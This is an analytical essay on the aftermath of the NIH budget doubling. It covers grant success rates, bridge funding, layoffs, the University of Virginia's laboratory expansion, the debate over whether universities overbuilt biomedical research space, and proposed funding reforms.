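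The timing also supports his view that the expansion started the rush of applications. Applications rose by 15% in 2003 and by 18% in 2004, the two largest increases in the table. The success rate was still at least 30% in the year before each increase, so scientists were not yet reacting to a visible fall in their odds.

His case is weaker for the following years. According to his slides, the number of applicants rose by more than 5,000 between 2003 and 2005. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, R01 applicants submitted an average of about 1.2 applications each in 2003. At that rate, the additional applicants would account for about three-quarters of the increase in project grant applications.

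Fewer awards can also increase the number of applicants in a year, even if the number of scientists stays the same. Someone who wins a grant in 2004 may not need to apply again until 2008, while someone who loses in 2004 and tries again in 2005 counts as an applicant in both years. Previously funded scientists submitted 77% of the additional R01 applications between 2003 and 2006, though some of them may have won their first grants during the doubling. Most likely, new capacity caused the first surge in applications and rejected scientists then prolonged it by reapplying.

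### The explanations Zerhouni rejected

Many scientists blamed NIH's own choices. In a newsletter that NIH published in summer 2006, Zerhouni rejected three of their explanations as myths.

- Some scientists thought NIH had moved money from basic to applied research. Zerhouni replied that the share for basic research had risen from 53.9% in 1998 to 55.8% in 2005.
- Others thought NIH was choosing too many of the topics itself, by inviting applications on particular subjects. Scientists had proposed the topics of 93% of R01s, he said, compared with 91% in 1995.
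- The third suspect was the NIH Roadmap, a program for research that cut across the interests of several institutes. He said it took about 1.2% of the budget and consisted of 345 grants at 133 institutions.

Zerhouni was defending his own agency and using its classifications, but the Roadmap was clearly too small to have much effect on success rates. It received about $340 million of the 2006 budget. If NIH had spent that on ordinary four-year grants instead, it could have made about 230 more awards a year, raising the success rate from 20.0% to 20.5%.

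According to NIH's budget tables, research project grants, including those for small businesses, fell from 60% of the agency's budget in 1998 to 55% in 2003, as spending on contracts and other programs grew faster. Scientists who thought NIH had shifted money away from these grants were partly right. But that shift can't explain why success rates fell after 2003, because the grants' share of the budget had risen slightly, to 56%, by 2006.

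### Did larger grants use up the money?

Stephan reports that the average yearly budget of a grant grew from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009, an increase of 57%. The biomedical price index rose by about 49% over the same period, so the real increase was only about 6%.

Most of the real growth in award size came during the doubling. By NIH's figures, the average new or renewed award rose by 33% between 1998 and 2003, or about 12% in real terms, then lost about 3% of its purchasing power by 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen write that NIH maintained the real value of awards after the doubling, but their table shows the average new R01 rising by only 4%, well below inflation.

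Larger grants help explain why a doubled budget paid for only 38% more awards in 2003, but they explain much less of the later fall in success rates. If award sizes had grown only with inflation since 1998, the money available in 2006 would have paid for about 9,900 awards instead of 9,128, and the success rate would have been about 22% instead of 20%.

Inflation had a much larger effect. If the average award had stayed at its 1998 level of $255,000, the same money would have paid for about 13,200 awards and kept the success rate at 29%. Zerhouni's estimate that costs and inflation caused only a fifth of the problem is therefore reasonable for the years after 2003, but too low for the whole period since 1998.

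Stephan attributes part of the growth in grant size to soft money, since more faculty were charging a larger share of their salaries to grants. That is plausible, but annual funding per award rose by only about $37,000 after inflation during the doubling, roughly a third of a $100,000 salary. If scientists charged much more additional salary than that to a grant, they must have spent less of it on something else.

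Larger grants may also attract more applications. The National Science Foundation increased its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. It made 13% more awards, but proposals rose by 58% and the share it funded fell from 30% to 21%. NSF's budget had grown more modestly than NIH's, so an agency can end up with far more applicants than it can support even without a boom as large as the doubling.

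## Who paid when grant income fell short?

A scientist who lost an NIH grant usually turned first to her university for bridge funding. If that failed, her staff lost their jobs. The university then had to pay for a half-empty laboratory with money from patients, donors, its endowment or its students.

### Bridge funding

By 2012, 67 of the 74 medical schools that answered an AAMC survey had a formal policy on bridge funding (*An Assessment of Bridge Funding in U.S. Medical Schools*, 2013). Fifty-nine schools limited an award to $100,000 or less. An average NIH project grant at about that time covered $355,000 a year in direct costs, so $100,000 would have kept a laboratory with one such grant running for less than four months.

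A decision from NIH could take longer than that. HuffPost's *Sequestration Ushers In A Dark Age For Science In America* describes William Jackson, who studied viruses at the Medical College of Wisconsin. He applied in February 2013 and did not expect a final answer until the fall. He had $235,000 in bridge money, an unusually large amount, which would last until the next summer. If NIH turned him down, he would have to close his laboratory.

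The AAMC also read the policies that 49 schools had posted online. Thirty-two let scientists spend bridge money on staff, supplies and animals, but only 17 let them pay their own salaries with it. Bridge funding therefore did more to keep laboratories running than to protect lead scientists whose salaries depended on grants. At 27 schools, the scientist's department had to contribute matching funds.

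At five schools that reported results to the AAMC, an average of 63% of the scientists who received bridge funding later won outside grants. Three schools had spent a total of $11.5 million and counted $123.3 million in grants that followed. These results probably overstate the effect of bridge funding, because schools picked the scientists who were most likely to succeed anyway. Duke, for example, which started its program in early 2007, judged applicants partly on how well they answered the NIH reviewers' criticisms, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Research fund pool runs dry* (2008).

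Some scientists paid out of their own pockets. Yuntao Wu, an HIV researcher at George Mason University, let his technician go and took out a $35,000 loan to keep his laboratory open, HuffPost reported. An online fundraiser had raised just over $20,000 to help him repay it.

### Vacancies and lost jobs

Universities can save money without layoffs by leaving posts empty. In 2013 Case Western Reserve University was not planning layoffs but was filling vacancies more selectively, according to The Nation's *Survey 81 percent universities say sequester has directly affected research activities*. One university employee expected a smaller workforce within 18 months.

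In 2006, Boston University's medical school was putting up buildings and still winning more grants, BU Today reported in *MED Grants Flourish Despite NIH Cuts*. In 2013, its research funding was 16% lower than the year before, and some of its research centers were laying people off, according to Boston University's *MED Grapples with Major Sequestration Cuts* (2013).

Duke's clinical research institute did not renew 56 of its more than 1,000 positions in March 2013, though it found other jobs for several of those affected. *Duke Clinical Research Institute cuts 56 jobs* (2013), in the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, linked the decision to federal budget cuts. But the institute's director cited "specific business needs", and industry was already paying for about 60% of the institute's research by 2008, so NIH funding may have had little to do with the decision.

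The people who lost their jobs were mostly laboratory staff paid from grants. The University of Virginia itself did not pay most of its research staff, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *UVA labs in limbo as NIH spins its wheels during shutdown*. "If the NIH grants go away, the researchers go away," said Anindya Dutta, who chaired the university's biochemistry department.

Professors' own pay is harder to trace. Richard Harris reported on NPR that scientists who lost their funding often lost much of their salaries too, but he gave no figures.

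About 16% of scientists who held an R01 in 2012, or some 3,500 people, had lost it a year later, according to an NPR count in MPR News' *US science suffering from booms and busts in funding*. Some of this was ordinary turnover. Roughly a quarter of NIH grants end each year, and even in 2003 half of all R01 renewal applications failed, so perhaps one holder in eight would have lost a grant in a good year.

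### Why did so many losses come in 2013?

The doubling had been over for ten years by then. Two later events had changed the timing of the losses.

The first was the 2009 stimulus act. If NIH spent its extra $10.4 billion evenly over two years, it had $5.2 billion a year on top of a regular budget of about $30.5 billion. The money arrived as the financial crisis was shrinking universities' endowments, and they could use it to keep laboratories going. When it ran out, NIH's total spending would have dropped by about 15%, more than the 11% of purchasing power that the regular budget had lost in the six years after the doubling. The stimulus postponed the adjustment and then repeated the pattern of the doubling on a smaller scale, with a quick rise followed by a stop.

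Olga Gursky, a biophysicist at Boston University, cut salaries in her laboratory when one of her grants, which came from the stimulus, expired. She went a year without that money. A new $1.5 million NIH grant relieved the shortage in 2013. She told HuffPost that "we needed another stimulus" but got sequestration instead.

The second event was sequestration, a package of automatic federal spending cuts that began in March 2013 and took $1.7 billion from NIH that year. It worsened the troubles that scientists interviewed in 2013 blamed on it, but a university that had not expanded would have had fewer grant-paid people to lose.

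### The University of Virginia

The University of Virginia planned part of its expansion during the doubling and built most of it afterward. The state authorized a new medical research building, later named Carter-Harrison, in 1999. The medical school broke ground in September 2005, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Medical School breaks ground on new $71 million research facility* (2005). The building had room for nearly 240 scientists and laboratory staff. State bonds supplied $24.3 million of its $70.7 million cost, the university $20 million and donors the rest, according to UVA Health's *UVA dedicates new Carter-Harrison Research Building*. Taxpayers and donors therefore carried much of the risk that the building would stand empty.

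The university's NIH funding peaked at $159 million in 2005. Two years later, its leaders still thought their main problem was a shortage of laboratories. The provost, Arthur Garson, said in The Cavalier Daily's *Board plans new research facilities* (2007) that none of the three schools involved in science had any space for researchers.

By then the university had also tried to raise its standing by recruiting "star scientists". Its $126 million recruitment program had brought in six people for $20 million. To attract a seventh, the neurobiologist Joseph Takahashi, the university built an animal laboratory in a $35 million underground facility and a custom research laboratory in another building, but he turned the job down. The president, John Casteen, called building to order for recruits a "disaster", according to The Washington Times (2007). But he also said, "If there's an arms race,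 then we're losing it," and concluded that the university should build more.

Casteen described the program more favorably in a public letter a few days later (University of Virginia, 2007). He expected the six recruits to bring in some $40 million over three years. The board had just approved three more science buildings, which brought the research space in design or under construction to about 300,000 square feet. Casteen listed bonds, indirect-cost payments and gifts among the ways to pay for such projects. He wanted the university to grow as fast as its best competitors and did not mention that the NIH budget had stopped growing.

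Biomedical laboratory space at the university grew by 79% between 2007 and 2013, which NPR called a doubling. The university planned to house about 700 additional scientists and technicians in two of the new buildings, and counted on their grants to pay part of the cost. But its NIH funding fell to $110 million in 2013, 31% below the peak, and that year it eliminated more than 300 research jobs. NPR did not say how many of the 700 people the university had hired before the cuts.

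About 30 of its scientists lost R01s between 2012 and 2013. One was Dan Burke, a biochemist funded continuously since 1987, who dismissed his staff and planned to close his laboratory. He told NPR that many institutions had been "hogs to the trough". Another biochemist, Patrick Grant, had gone from a dozen researchers to two. Ian Glomski, who had worked on anthrax, left science to start a distillery.

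Sequestration explains only part of the University of Virginia's shortfall. The university expected to lose up to $12 million in research funding to sequestration in 2013, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Research on the chopping block as UVA faces sequestration*. Its yearly NIH funding had fallen by $49 million since 2005.

The specialized rooms were the emptiest. Harris reported that new facilities for small animals and for dangerous germs, which are expensive to build and hard to convert to anything else, were "lightly used". A local website's article, *NPR visits UVA while looking at federal spending cycles in research* (2014), called the new buildings "largely underutilized", but NPR had said that only of the specialist facilities. Neither report gave an occupancy rate. At Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, where NIH funding had also fallen, the obesity researcher Robert Waterland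 told NPR that his hallway was starting to feel like a ghost town.

The University of Virginia raised tuition to help close its budget gap. It is unclear how much of the increase paid for laboratories, because the state had also reduced its support, to about 10% of the university's funding. Tom Skalak, the vice president for research, defended spending some tuition on laboratories. He said undergraduates could work in them, and he thought it "very acceptable, in fact desirable" for their fees to support that.

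Skalak also said the university's overbuilding was "extremely moderate" compared with that of larger institutions and some big private medical centers. Harris replied that the university's laboratory space had grown at twice the national rate. Both could be right, since a small campus can grow quickly and still have less empty space than a large one. But Skalak gave no figures for the other institutions, and worse overbuilding elsewhere did not help students paying higher tuition in Charlottesville.

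He expected federal support to recover, and eventually some of it did. The UVA School of Medicine reported $163 million in NIH awards in its 2024 annual report, slightly more than the whole university received in 2005 but about 40% less after adjusting for the price of research. The university is now building again. It has put $150 million toward a biotechnology institute, which is also funded by a large gift and $50 million from the state, and plans to hire about 100 scientists, according to Virginia Business.

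### Money from patients, endowments and students

Income from treating patients was a major source of bridge funding, according to the AAMC. But a hospital's income can fall at the same time as its grants. NIH supported nearly a quarter of the workforce at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. After sequestration, the center told employees that the payments it received for treating uninsured patients were also shrinking.

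Endowments probably paid for some of the shortfall. Stephan compared the size of universities' endowments with what they spent on research from their own funds. Until the mid-2000s, endowments grew faster than this spending at most institutions, so they could have covered it. She cautioned that this does not prove they did, and that nobody had worked out where universities' own research money came from.

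The best evidence about students comes from before the doubling. In *Who Bears the Growing Cost of Science at Universities?*, Ehrenberg, Rizzo and Jakubson (2003) studied what else changed when a university spent more of its own money on research, using data on 228 research universities from 1976–77 to 1997–98. They compared each university with itself over time, allowing for national trends and changes in its endowment, gifts, state support and share of graduate students.

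| | Private universities | Public universities |
|---|---|---|
| Own research spending per professor, start of period | $7,700 | $7,600 |
| Own research spending per professor, end of period | $17,500 | $31,300 |
| Estimated effect on students per professor | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Estimated effect on yearly tuition | +$165 to +$945 | no clear effect |

The dollar figures are in 1998 prices. Ehrenberg and his colleagues preferred the lower tuition estimate, and even the higher one was less than 5% of the $20,000 or more that selective private research universities charged. They called the effects surprisingly small.

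The effects on each student were small, but together they may cover much of the cost. An imaginary private university with 1,000 professors and 10,000 students that spends another $10,000 per professor on research would need $10 million a year. An extra $165 from every student would raise $1.65 million. Going from 10 students per professor to 10.5 would mean employing 48 fewer professors, which would save up to $4.8 million at $100,000 each, though less if the university hired lecturers to replace some of them. On these assumptions, students could bear half of the cost or more, but Stephan concluded from the same research that they bore only a small part. The study can't settle this, and because its data end in 1998, it can't show what universities did when their grants fell short after 2003.

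There is even less evidence that other departments paid. Ehrenberg and his colleagues thought spending on science might have reduced travel money and graduate stipends in the humanities, but they did not test this. Ehrenberg had earlier found that scientists' share of faculty posts in arts and sciences colleges at leading private universities had not grown over 20 years.

### Which schools did well?

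Brown University's expansion succeeded, at least at first. The university increased its laboratory space by 75% in three years. Over five years, its biology and medicine division and partner hospitals doubled their outside funding to $200 million, according to Providence Business News' *Federal funding spurs medical research*. That was in 2008, however, and the success may not have lasted. Boston University had also looked healthy at first, in 2006.

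Duke's NIH grants also rose, from $350 million in fiscal 2005 to $388 million in 2006, moving it from fifth to second in the national ranking. The increase was partly due to two exceptionally large awards, according to Duke Today's *NIH's Budget Flatlines*. NIH funding fell at the University of Virginia, which had received less than half as much as Duke in 2005.

Stephan expected this pattern. She thought the losses would fall mainly on weaker institutions because the leading ones had kept their share of NIH money. Baylor fits less well, since it had $252 million in NIH funding in 2002, far more than Virginia ever received, and was down to $184 million by 2013.

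Some laboratories struggled even at successful schools. Yale's medical school rose from eighth to fifth in NIH funding in a single year, but its dean told the Yale Daily News that many of the school's laboratories had shrunk.

### Postdocs and doctoral students

Young scientists were the easiest people for a university to stop paying. Dutta, the Virginia department chair, won a $1.3 million grant in 2007 with a proposal that scored in the top 2%. NIH rejected his 2012 application, which scored in the 18th percentile. He told HuffPost that he might have to kill his research mice to keep his postdoc. A few days later he told the postdoc that the job would end in December.

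Many more people were in that position than before the doubling. Stephan reports that the number of life-science postdocs grew by almost 33% between 1997 and 2008, and the yearly number of new doctorates by almost 38%. NIH's budget grew by about 55% in real terms over the same period, so the money that paid for trainees' work grew faster than their numbers. But there was a shortage of the permanent jobs they were training for, because medical schools had stopped adding PhDs to their faculties.

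New life-science PhDs were affected early. The share who graduated with a definite commitment (a signed contract, a postdoc or a job to return to) fell from 2002 onward, starting while the budget was still rising. Of those who had one, a growing share went into postdocs.

The doubling had also done less for newcomers than for established scientists. The share of investigators with more than one R01 rose from 22% to 29%, according to Stephan, while the number of first-time investigators grew by less than 10%. The share of grant winners under 40 fell from almost a quarter in 1998 to less than 18% in 2010.

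In March 2008 seven institutions, including Harvard, Duke and Brown, published *A Broken Pipeline?*, a report that profiled 12 junior researchers. One was Kristin Newby, a Duke cardiologist who at 47 was still waiting for her first R01 and relied mainly on private funding. Another, Tricia Serio of Brown, feared losing "an entire generation of researchers". According to Brown University's (2008) summary of the report, first-time applicants for an R01 had a success rate of 18%, and the average age at which scientists won their first had risen from 39 in 1990 to 43.

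The seven institutions wanted Congress to give NIH more money, and they chose the 12 researchers to make that case. Flat budgets can't have caused most of the rise in age, because the average was already almost 43 in 2005, two years after the doubling ended. The institutions were also doing better than their young scientists. *Bold research ideas threatened by funding cuts* (2008), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center's newsletter, acknowledged that Vanderbilt, one of the seven, was receiving record NIH funding, though most of the money was going to larger, established programs. To protect its new scientists, Brown had doubled its average start-up commitment for biologists in recent years, largely because NIH grants had become so hard for them to win.

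In the late 1990s, a National Research Council committee led by the biologist Shirley Tilghman warned that universities were training too many life scientists. It recommended restraint in expanding graduate programs and asked universities to tell students what had become of earlier graduates. According to Stephan, the programs kept growing and universities made no effort to publish figures on their graduates' jobs. Professors needed students to staff their laboratories, and the committee had no power to change that.

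## Did universities build too much?

Universities added about 34 million square feet of biological and medical research space between 1998 and 2011. "Too much" could mean:

- more space than the country's biomedical research needed
- more than NIH grants could fill
- more than particular universities could afford

A building can be excessive in one of these ways but not in another. If Congress halved NIH's budget, cancer would be just as worth studying, but many laboratories would lose the grants that keep them busy. A rich university can afford a half-empty building that would strain a poorer university's budget. The national total of research space can be about right even if some universities have far more than they can use.

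People who argued about overbuilding meant different things by it. Alberts objected in 2010 that NIH's budget could not grow fast enough to fill the new buildings. Stephan also worried about which universities would be left paying for them. In a 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Bienenstock, Arvin and Korn set out to refute the claim that there was more space than was "necessary to meet the nation's needs". They measured those needs by how much money NIH awarded, so they ended up addressing Alberts's question about grants.

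### The case that they did

Some of the universities that built hoped to raise their standing, while others thought they had to expand just to maintain it. Once NIH's budget stopped growing, one university could win more grant money only if others won less. Shirley Tilghman, then president of Princeton, said about the hope of outcompeting everyone else that "this just can't be true for every academic medical center."

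This argument is strong because it only requires adding up the schools' plans, not estimating how much space research ought to have. Medical schools told the AAMC they expected 30% growth in grants by 2008. NIH's budget could not cover that growth, so many schools were bound to be disappointed, even if nobody could tell which.

Stephan told NPR in 2014 that "we greatly overbuilt the shopping malls". She said universities had been exuberant and thought they could keep hiring because the NIH budget would keep rising. Bourne wrote in 2018 that universities had "recklessly overbuilt laboratories" just as the growth in funding ended.

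A school that expected 30% more grant money and got 9% more might still have filled its new building with scientists who had been working in cramped ones.

### The case that they did not

Bienenstock and colleagues pointed out that Alberts had given no data to show that the country had too much space. They supplied data of their own, though they called their assessment "admittedly coarse-grained". They reasoned that NIH money largely determines how many scientists and trainees work at universities and what equipment they use, and therefore how much space they need. So they divided universities' biomedical research space by the NIH research and training money that universities won, adjusted for inflation.

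| Fiscal year | Square feet per $1 million of NIH funding |
|---|---|
| 1987–95 | just under 7,000 |
| 2003 | about 4,300 |
| 2011 | 5,700 |

Bienenstock and his co-authors took 7,000 square feet as a reasonable norm. By that standard, universities were badly short of space at the end of the doubling and still short eight years later. The researchers concluded that the construction begun during the doubling had met real needs, and they found no evidence of overbuilding nationally.

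They also thought it would do serious damage to stop reimbursing universities for construction debt, as they understood Alberts to want. The Ebola epidemic, they wrote, was a reminder that the country needed safe places to study dangerous germs.

They conceded that some universities might have overbuilt, and that buildings under construction in 2011 might "overshoot the mark". Medical schools with weak records of winning NIH grants had built laboratories, as had the successful ones, and many new medical schools were advertising "state of the art" research facilities. Korn knew the risks of borrowing, having co-written the 2007 AAMC article on medical schools' rising debt service. But if some universities had more space per dollar than the average, others must have had less, so they argued that tighter rules would hurt universities that were even shorter of space than the average suggested.

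### How much space does $1 million of research need?

In 2011, the ratio of space to dollars was 19% below the norm of 7,000 square feet per $1 million but 33% above the 2003 low of 4,300. Universities had 90.4 million square feet of biological and medical space that year. They would have needed 111 million to match the norm, 21 million more than they had, but only 68 million to match the 2003 low, which would have left 22 million to spare.

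Bienenstock and colleagues supported the figure of 7,000 only by noting that the ratio had held steady for eight years. A steady ratio means that space and money grew at the same pace, which could have happened whether universities had too little space, enough or too much. The norm also comes from a period when the government was already reimbursing interest on building loans. If Alberts was right that this encouraged universities to build too much, the norm already includes some of the excess.

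The 2003 ratio is no better as a standard, because the money had arrived faster than universities could build. According to NSF, HHS commitments to academic research and development rose 34% between fiscal 1996 and fiscal 1999, from $6.8 billion to $9.1 billion, while biological and medical space grew by only 6%. After four more years of large budget increases, some laboratories were probably overcrowded.

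The amount of space needed per dollar of research may also have changed. Animal research space in all fields grew from about 9 million square feet in 1992 to 16.7 million in 2003, according to the National Science Foundation. It grew about twice as fast as biological and medical space as a whole. If experiments used more mice, which need rooms of their own, $1 million of research may have needed more space in 2003 than in 1992. Bienenstock and his co-authors acknowledged that research might instead come to need less space per dollar, but found it hard to imagine how.

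### Does the choice of price index matter?

The article doesn't name the price index it uses to adjust for inflation. Combined with NSF's figures for space, its ratios imply that universities' NIH funding fell by only about 4% in real terms between 2003 and 2011. Adjusted by the biomedical index, NIH's whole budget fell by at least 11% over those years. The authors may have used a general price index, which usually rises more slowly, but universities could also have been getting a larger share of NIH's money.

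The biomedical index is the better choice. If postdocs' pay rises faster than consumer prices, universities can hire fewer postdocs with $1 million and need fewer benches for them. Adjusting for general inflation alone therefore overstates how much space the later money required.

Switching to a biomedical price index could eliminate the shortage. The 2011 ratio would have to be 23% higher to reach 7,000. The middle of the norm period was 1991, 20 years earlier. If biomedical prices rose one percentage point a year faster over those 20 years than the index used to calculate the ratio, the switch would raise the 2011 ratio by about 22% relative to the norm. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, biomedical prices rose about 1.5 points a year faster than consumer prices between 2004 and 2007.

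### What happened to the ratio after 2011?

A cruder ratio, of space to NIH's whole budget, covers the years up to 2023. The space figures through 2005 come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the later ones come from *Science and engineering research space in academic institutions*, by NSF's statistics office, NCSES. The budgets through 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service and are adjusted by the biomedical index. For 2023, the table uses the figure of "over $45 billion" from *Doubling Down* (Sampat 2023). That budget would be somewhat larger in 2024 prices, so the 2023 ratio is an upper bound.

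| Fiscal year | Biological and medical space, million sq ft | NIH budget in 2024 prices, $ billion | Square feet per $1 million | Change since 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 56.2 | 29.9 | 1,880 | |
| 2003 | 70.9 | 50.2 | 1,410 | −25% |
| 2005 | 78.2 | 49.1 | 1,590 | −15% |
| 2007 | 81.8 | 46.1 | 1,770 | −6% |
| 2009 | 86.6 | 44.8 | 1,930 | +3% |
| 2015 | 95.1 | 39.2 | 2,430 | +29% |
| 2023 | 101.2 | more than 45 | less than 2,250 | less than +20% |

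These ratios are much lower than those of Bienenstock and his co-authors, mainly because NIH's whole budget is larger than the part that universities receive, so only the changes in the ratios are comparable.

By this measure, universities had as much space per dollar in 2009 as before the doubling, and considerably more by 2015. Starting in 1998 slightly exaggerates the increase, because the ratio in the article had been falling since 1995. NIH's budget was $11.9 billion in 1996, so if biomedical prices rose by 3% the next year, the ratio for 1996 was about 1,960. The ratio had passed that level by 2011 and was 24% above it by 2015. It then fell because NIH's budget grew faster than universities' laboratory space.

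The whole NIH budget is an imperfect stand-in for universities' grants. According to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*, research project grants fell from 58.4% of the budget in 2001 to 53% in 2014. Space therefore grew even faster relative to those grants than relative to the whole budget. But companies, foundations and universities also pay for research in these laboratories. If their spending grew faster than NIH's, the table overstates the surplus.

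The space figures have problems too. *Science and Engineering Research Space at Academic Institutions* (Gibbons 2024) attributes a drop of 300,000 square feet in the University of Florida's reported health sciences space in 2023 to improved records. The university's purchase of a Scripps research institute also added almost 500,000 square feet of existing biological space to the academic total. Such changes matter for one university but are small beside a national total of 101 million square feet.

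The table shows that the national shortage disappears under one reasonable choice of price index, so the article's finding depends too heavily on that choice to rule out overbuilding. The table doesn't prove, however, that laboratories stood empty.

### Are old and new laboratories equivalent?

In these ratios, a laboratory with failing ventilation counts as much as a new one of the same size. In 2005 universities rated about a fifth of their biological and medical space, or 16 million square feet, as needing renovation or replacement, according to the National Science Foundation. Some of the new buildings may have replaced rooms that were barely usable, which would support the view that universities were short of good space.

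But more building did little to improve the overall condition of university laboratories. Universities added 23 million square feet of biological and medical space between 2005 and 2023, yet they still rated 19% of such space as needing renovation or replacement, according to NCSES's *Condition of science and engineering research space in academic institutions*. Universities rated their own space, and in 2005 they judged rooms against their current research, so a room's rating could fall because the research had changed. Even so, a university worried about old laboratories could have renovated them instead of adding new ones.

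### What does a national average hide?

If a tenth of universities' NIH money went to schools with 12,000 square feet per $1 million and the rest went to schools with 5,000, the average would be 5,700, the actual figure for 2011. Bienenstock and colleagues were right that the second group would have less space than the average suggests. But the first group would still have to pay for more than twice the average space per NIH dollar, and crowded universities elsewhere couldn't help by moving into its laboratories.

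The University of Virginia built more laboratory space than its grants could support. Its space grew while its NIH funding fell, and by 2013 it had about two and a half times as much space per dollar of NIH money as before the expansion, even without adjusting for inflation. The national ratio rose by 33% between 2003 and 2011.

### Did universities plan badly, or did Congress let them down?

After three decades of growth, universities had reason to expect more. When the growth stopped, Bourne wrote in 2013, they blamed gridlock in Congress and a weak economy. He thought they should share the responsibility, because they had spent four decades hiring more scientists, building more laboratories and making salaries more dependent on grants.

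Congress made planning difficult. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* describes the doubling as a surprise and NIH's budgets as very hard to predict, partly because Congress makes last-minute changes. NIH also has to spend each year's budget within the year, so it could not save money from the doubling for the lean years that followed. But if budgets are that hard to predict, a university should be wary of taking out a 30-year loan that depends on them. Congress had promised nothing beyond 2003, and *Science* had warned in 2001 of trouble ahead.

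*Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms*, an essay by a biologist, compares the universities' expansion to the speculation behind the financial crisis. The comparison fits in one respect, since borrowers who count on continued growth can each look prudent while it lasts but all get into trouble at once when it stops.

Even FASEB, which had lobbied for larger NIH budgets, held the research community partly responsible, along with Congress. FASEB's *Sustaining Discovery in Biological and Medical Sciences* (2015) asked for predictable funding and permission to carry money over from one year to the next. To make "wasteful overcapacity" less likely, it also asked the research community to examine the effect of reducing incentives to borrow for new buildings, and wanted university rankings to reward stability.

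How much blame a university deserves depends largely on when it committed to building. One that approved a building in 2001 should have known that NIH's 14% annual increases would end, and the 1970s were a precedent for a decade of flat funding. But federal research spending roughly kept up with inflation in the 1970s, so even a cautious planner could have failed to foresee that NIH's budget would lose more than a fifth of its purchasing power after 2003.

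A university that started a building in 2006 had much less excuse, because NIH's budget had been losing purchasing power for more than two years. Universities still added between 3.6 and 4.8 million square feet of biological and medical space in every two-year period from 2005 to 2013. Growth stopped only between 2013 and 2015, when biological space shrank by 2.3%, according to Gibbons. Some of the later space came from projects that universities could no longer sensibly cancel, but they were also still starting new ones.

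### What data would settle the question?

NCSES has released individual universities' survey answers for 2003 to 2023, in files that researchers can link to other data about the same institutions. NIH publishes its awards by institution. Researchers could use both to calculate how much NIH money each university won per square foot, and whether the universities that expanded most fell furthest behind on that measure. They would also need individual answers from the surveys of the 1990s to see how each university stood before the doubling.

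To find out which universities could afford their research buildings, researchers would need to know each one's yearly debt service on them, how much of that it recovered through indirect-cost payments, and how much of the construction cost donors and states had covered. A university that filled only half of a donated building may have wasted space without endangering its budget, but one that borrowed the whole cost could have been in trouble with far fewer empty rooms.

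The room surveys that universities use to negotiate indirect-cost rates may be the best evidence on empty rooms. Surveys from 2000 and 2010 could show whether scientists filled the new laboratories, spread out into them or left their old ones vacant. The forecasts that university boards saw when they approved each building would help settle who was to blame for any overbuilding, especially if the forecasts included an estimate of what would happen if NIH's budget stopped growing.

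## Are universities less exposed to a funding stop today?

Universities are probably not less exposed today. They had 43% more biological and medical research space in 2023 than in 2003, and NIH's estimated budget for fiscal 2026 buys about 10% less research than its 2003 budget did. Since 2025 universities have also faced a different kind of risk, because the government canceled grants partway through and tried to cut indirect-cost payments on all NIH grants at once.

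The AAMC's 2009 salary figures are too old to show whether scientists now depend less on soft money. But the main proposals for making universities less exposed date from 2008 to 2014, so NIH, Congress and the universities have had plenty of time to act on them.

### A limit on salaries paid from grants

In 2013 Bourne proposed that universities, scientists and NIH agree to limit the share of salary that faculty who lead research can draw from research project grants. The limit would start at 90% and fall by ten percentage points every five years until it reached 50%. If NIH had started in 2013, the limit would now be 70% and would reach 50% in 2033.

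If a medical school employs 100 scientists at $150,000 each and grants pay 95% of their salaries, the school pays $750,000 a year. It would pay $1.5 million under the 90% limit and $7.5 million under the 50% limit. Research would not lose the $6.75 million in grant money freed by the 50% limit, because the scientists could spend it on technicians or postdocs.

The limit would work mainly by slowing hiring, since a school that has to find $75,000 a year for each new scientist will think harder about how many it can afford. It would do less to protect people who already have jobs. A school could still dismiss a scientist who lost her grants, and her technicians and postdocs would depend on grants as much as before.

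A 50% limit on salary from grants would also leave many faculty unaffected, because the average researcher without an MD drew about half of their salary from grants in 2009. It would mostly affect research-track faculty and others with little guaranteed pay. Bourne also wanted to abolish faculty-like posts with no institutional salary. He argued that soft money made researchers less willing to teach and weakened the loyalty between them and their universities.

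Bourne's other proposals concerned the people who do most of the laboratory work. He proposed employing more permanent staff scientists in laboratories, limiting postdoc positions to five years, and having NIH pay all doctoral students through training grants instead of research grants. He wrote that universities track students on training grants but track the others poorly, so nobody knows how many others there are or what becomes of them. As long as professors can pay students from research grants, a budget boom automatically produces more students.

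### Changing what the government reimburses

In their 2014 paper, Alberts, Kirschner, Tilghman and Varmus blamed the trouble on a longstanding assumption that American biomedical research would keep growing quickly. In passages quoted by The Incidental Economist, they called for predictable federal budgets, a different mix of people in laboratories, and an end to government policies that encourage unsustainable growth. They singled out two such policies, paying universities overhead on grant-funded salaries and reimbursing debt on new buildings.

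The earlier example of a $100 million laboratory shows what a change in the second policy could do. The school borrows the whole cost at 5% over 30 years, and federally funded research fills 80% of the space.

| What the government reimburses | School pays in year 1, $ million | School pays over 40 years, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and depreciation (current rules) | 0.5 | 39 |
| Depreciation only | 4.5 | 115 |
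| Neither | 6.5 | 195 |

If the grants disappear, the school owes its lenders $6.5 million a year in every row, whatever the reimbursement rules. But under the current rules its yearly bill would jump from $0.5 million to $6.5 million, while a school that had never been reimbursed for interest would already be paying $4.5 million. That school would have had to find the $4.5 million a year before it started building, the kind of test Alberts thought universities should face.

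The table also supports Bienenstock, Arvin and Korn's objection to ending reimbursement. A rule that nearly triples a school's cost would stop useful projects as well as speculative ones.

It would also favor rich universities. One that paid $100 million from its endowment could still recover $80 million through depreciation, although it would give up the investment income. A poorer university would have to borrow and pay all the interest itself. The government could reduce this problem by still reimbursing interest on renovations, or on buildings that replace worn-out ones. Universities have enough worn-out space that they would still have plenty to build under such a rule.

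### Saving money in good years

In Issues in Science and Technology in 2008, Freeman and Van Reenen proposed accepting that budgets would go up and down and preparing for it. Agencies would add a "stabilization overhead" to each research grant, and universities would have to save it for bridge funding. The plan would get around the rule that NIH must spend its budget within the year, because the universities would do the saving.

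Freeman and Van Reenen did not say how large the payment should be. NIH's budgets for the five years of the doubling add up to about $104 billion. If 82% of that went outside the agency, as in 2023, an extra 3% on that share would have produced a reserve of about $2.6 billion.

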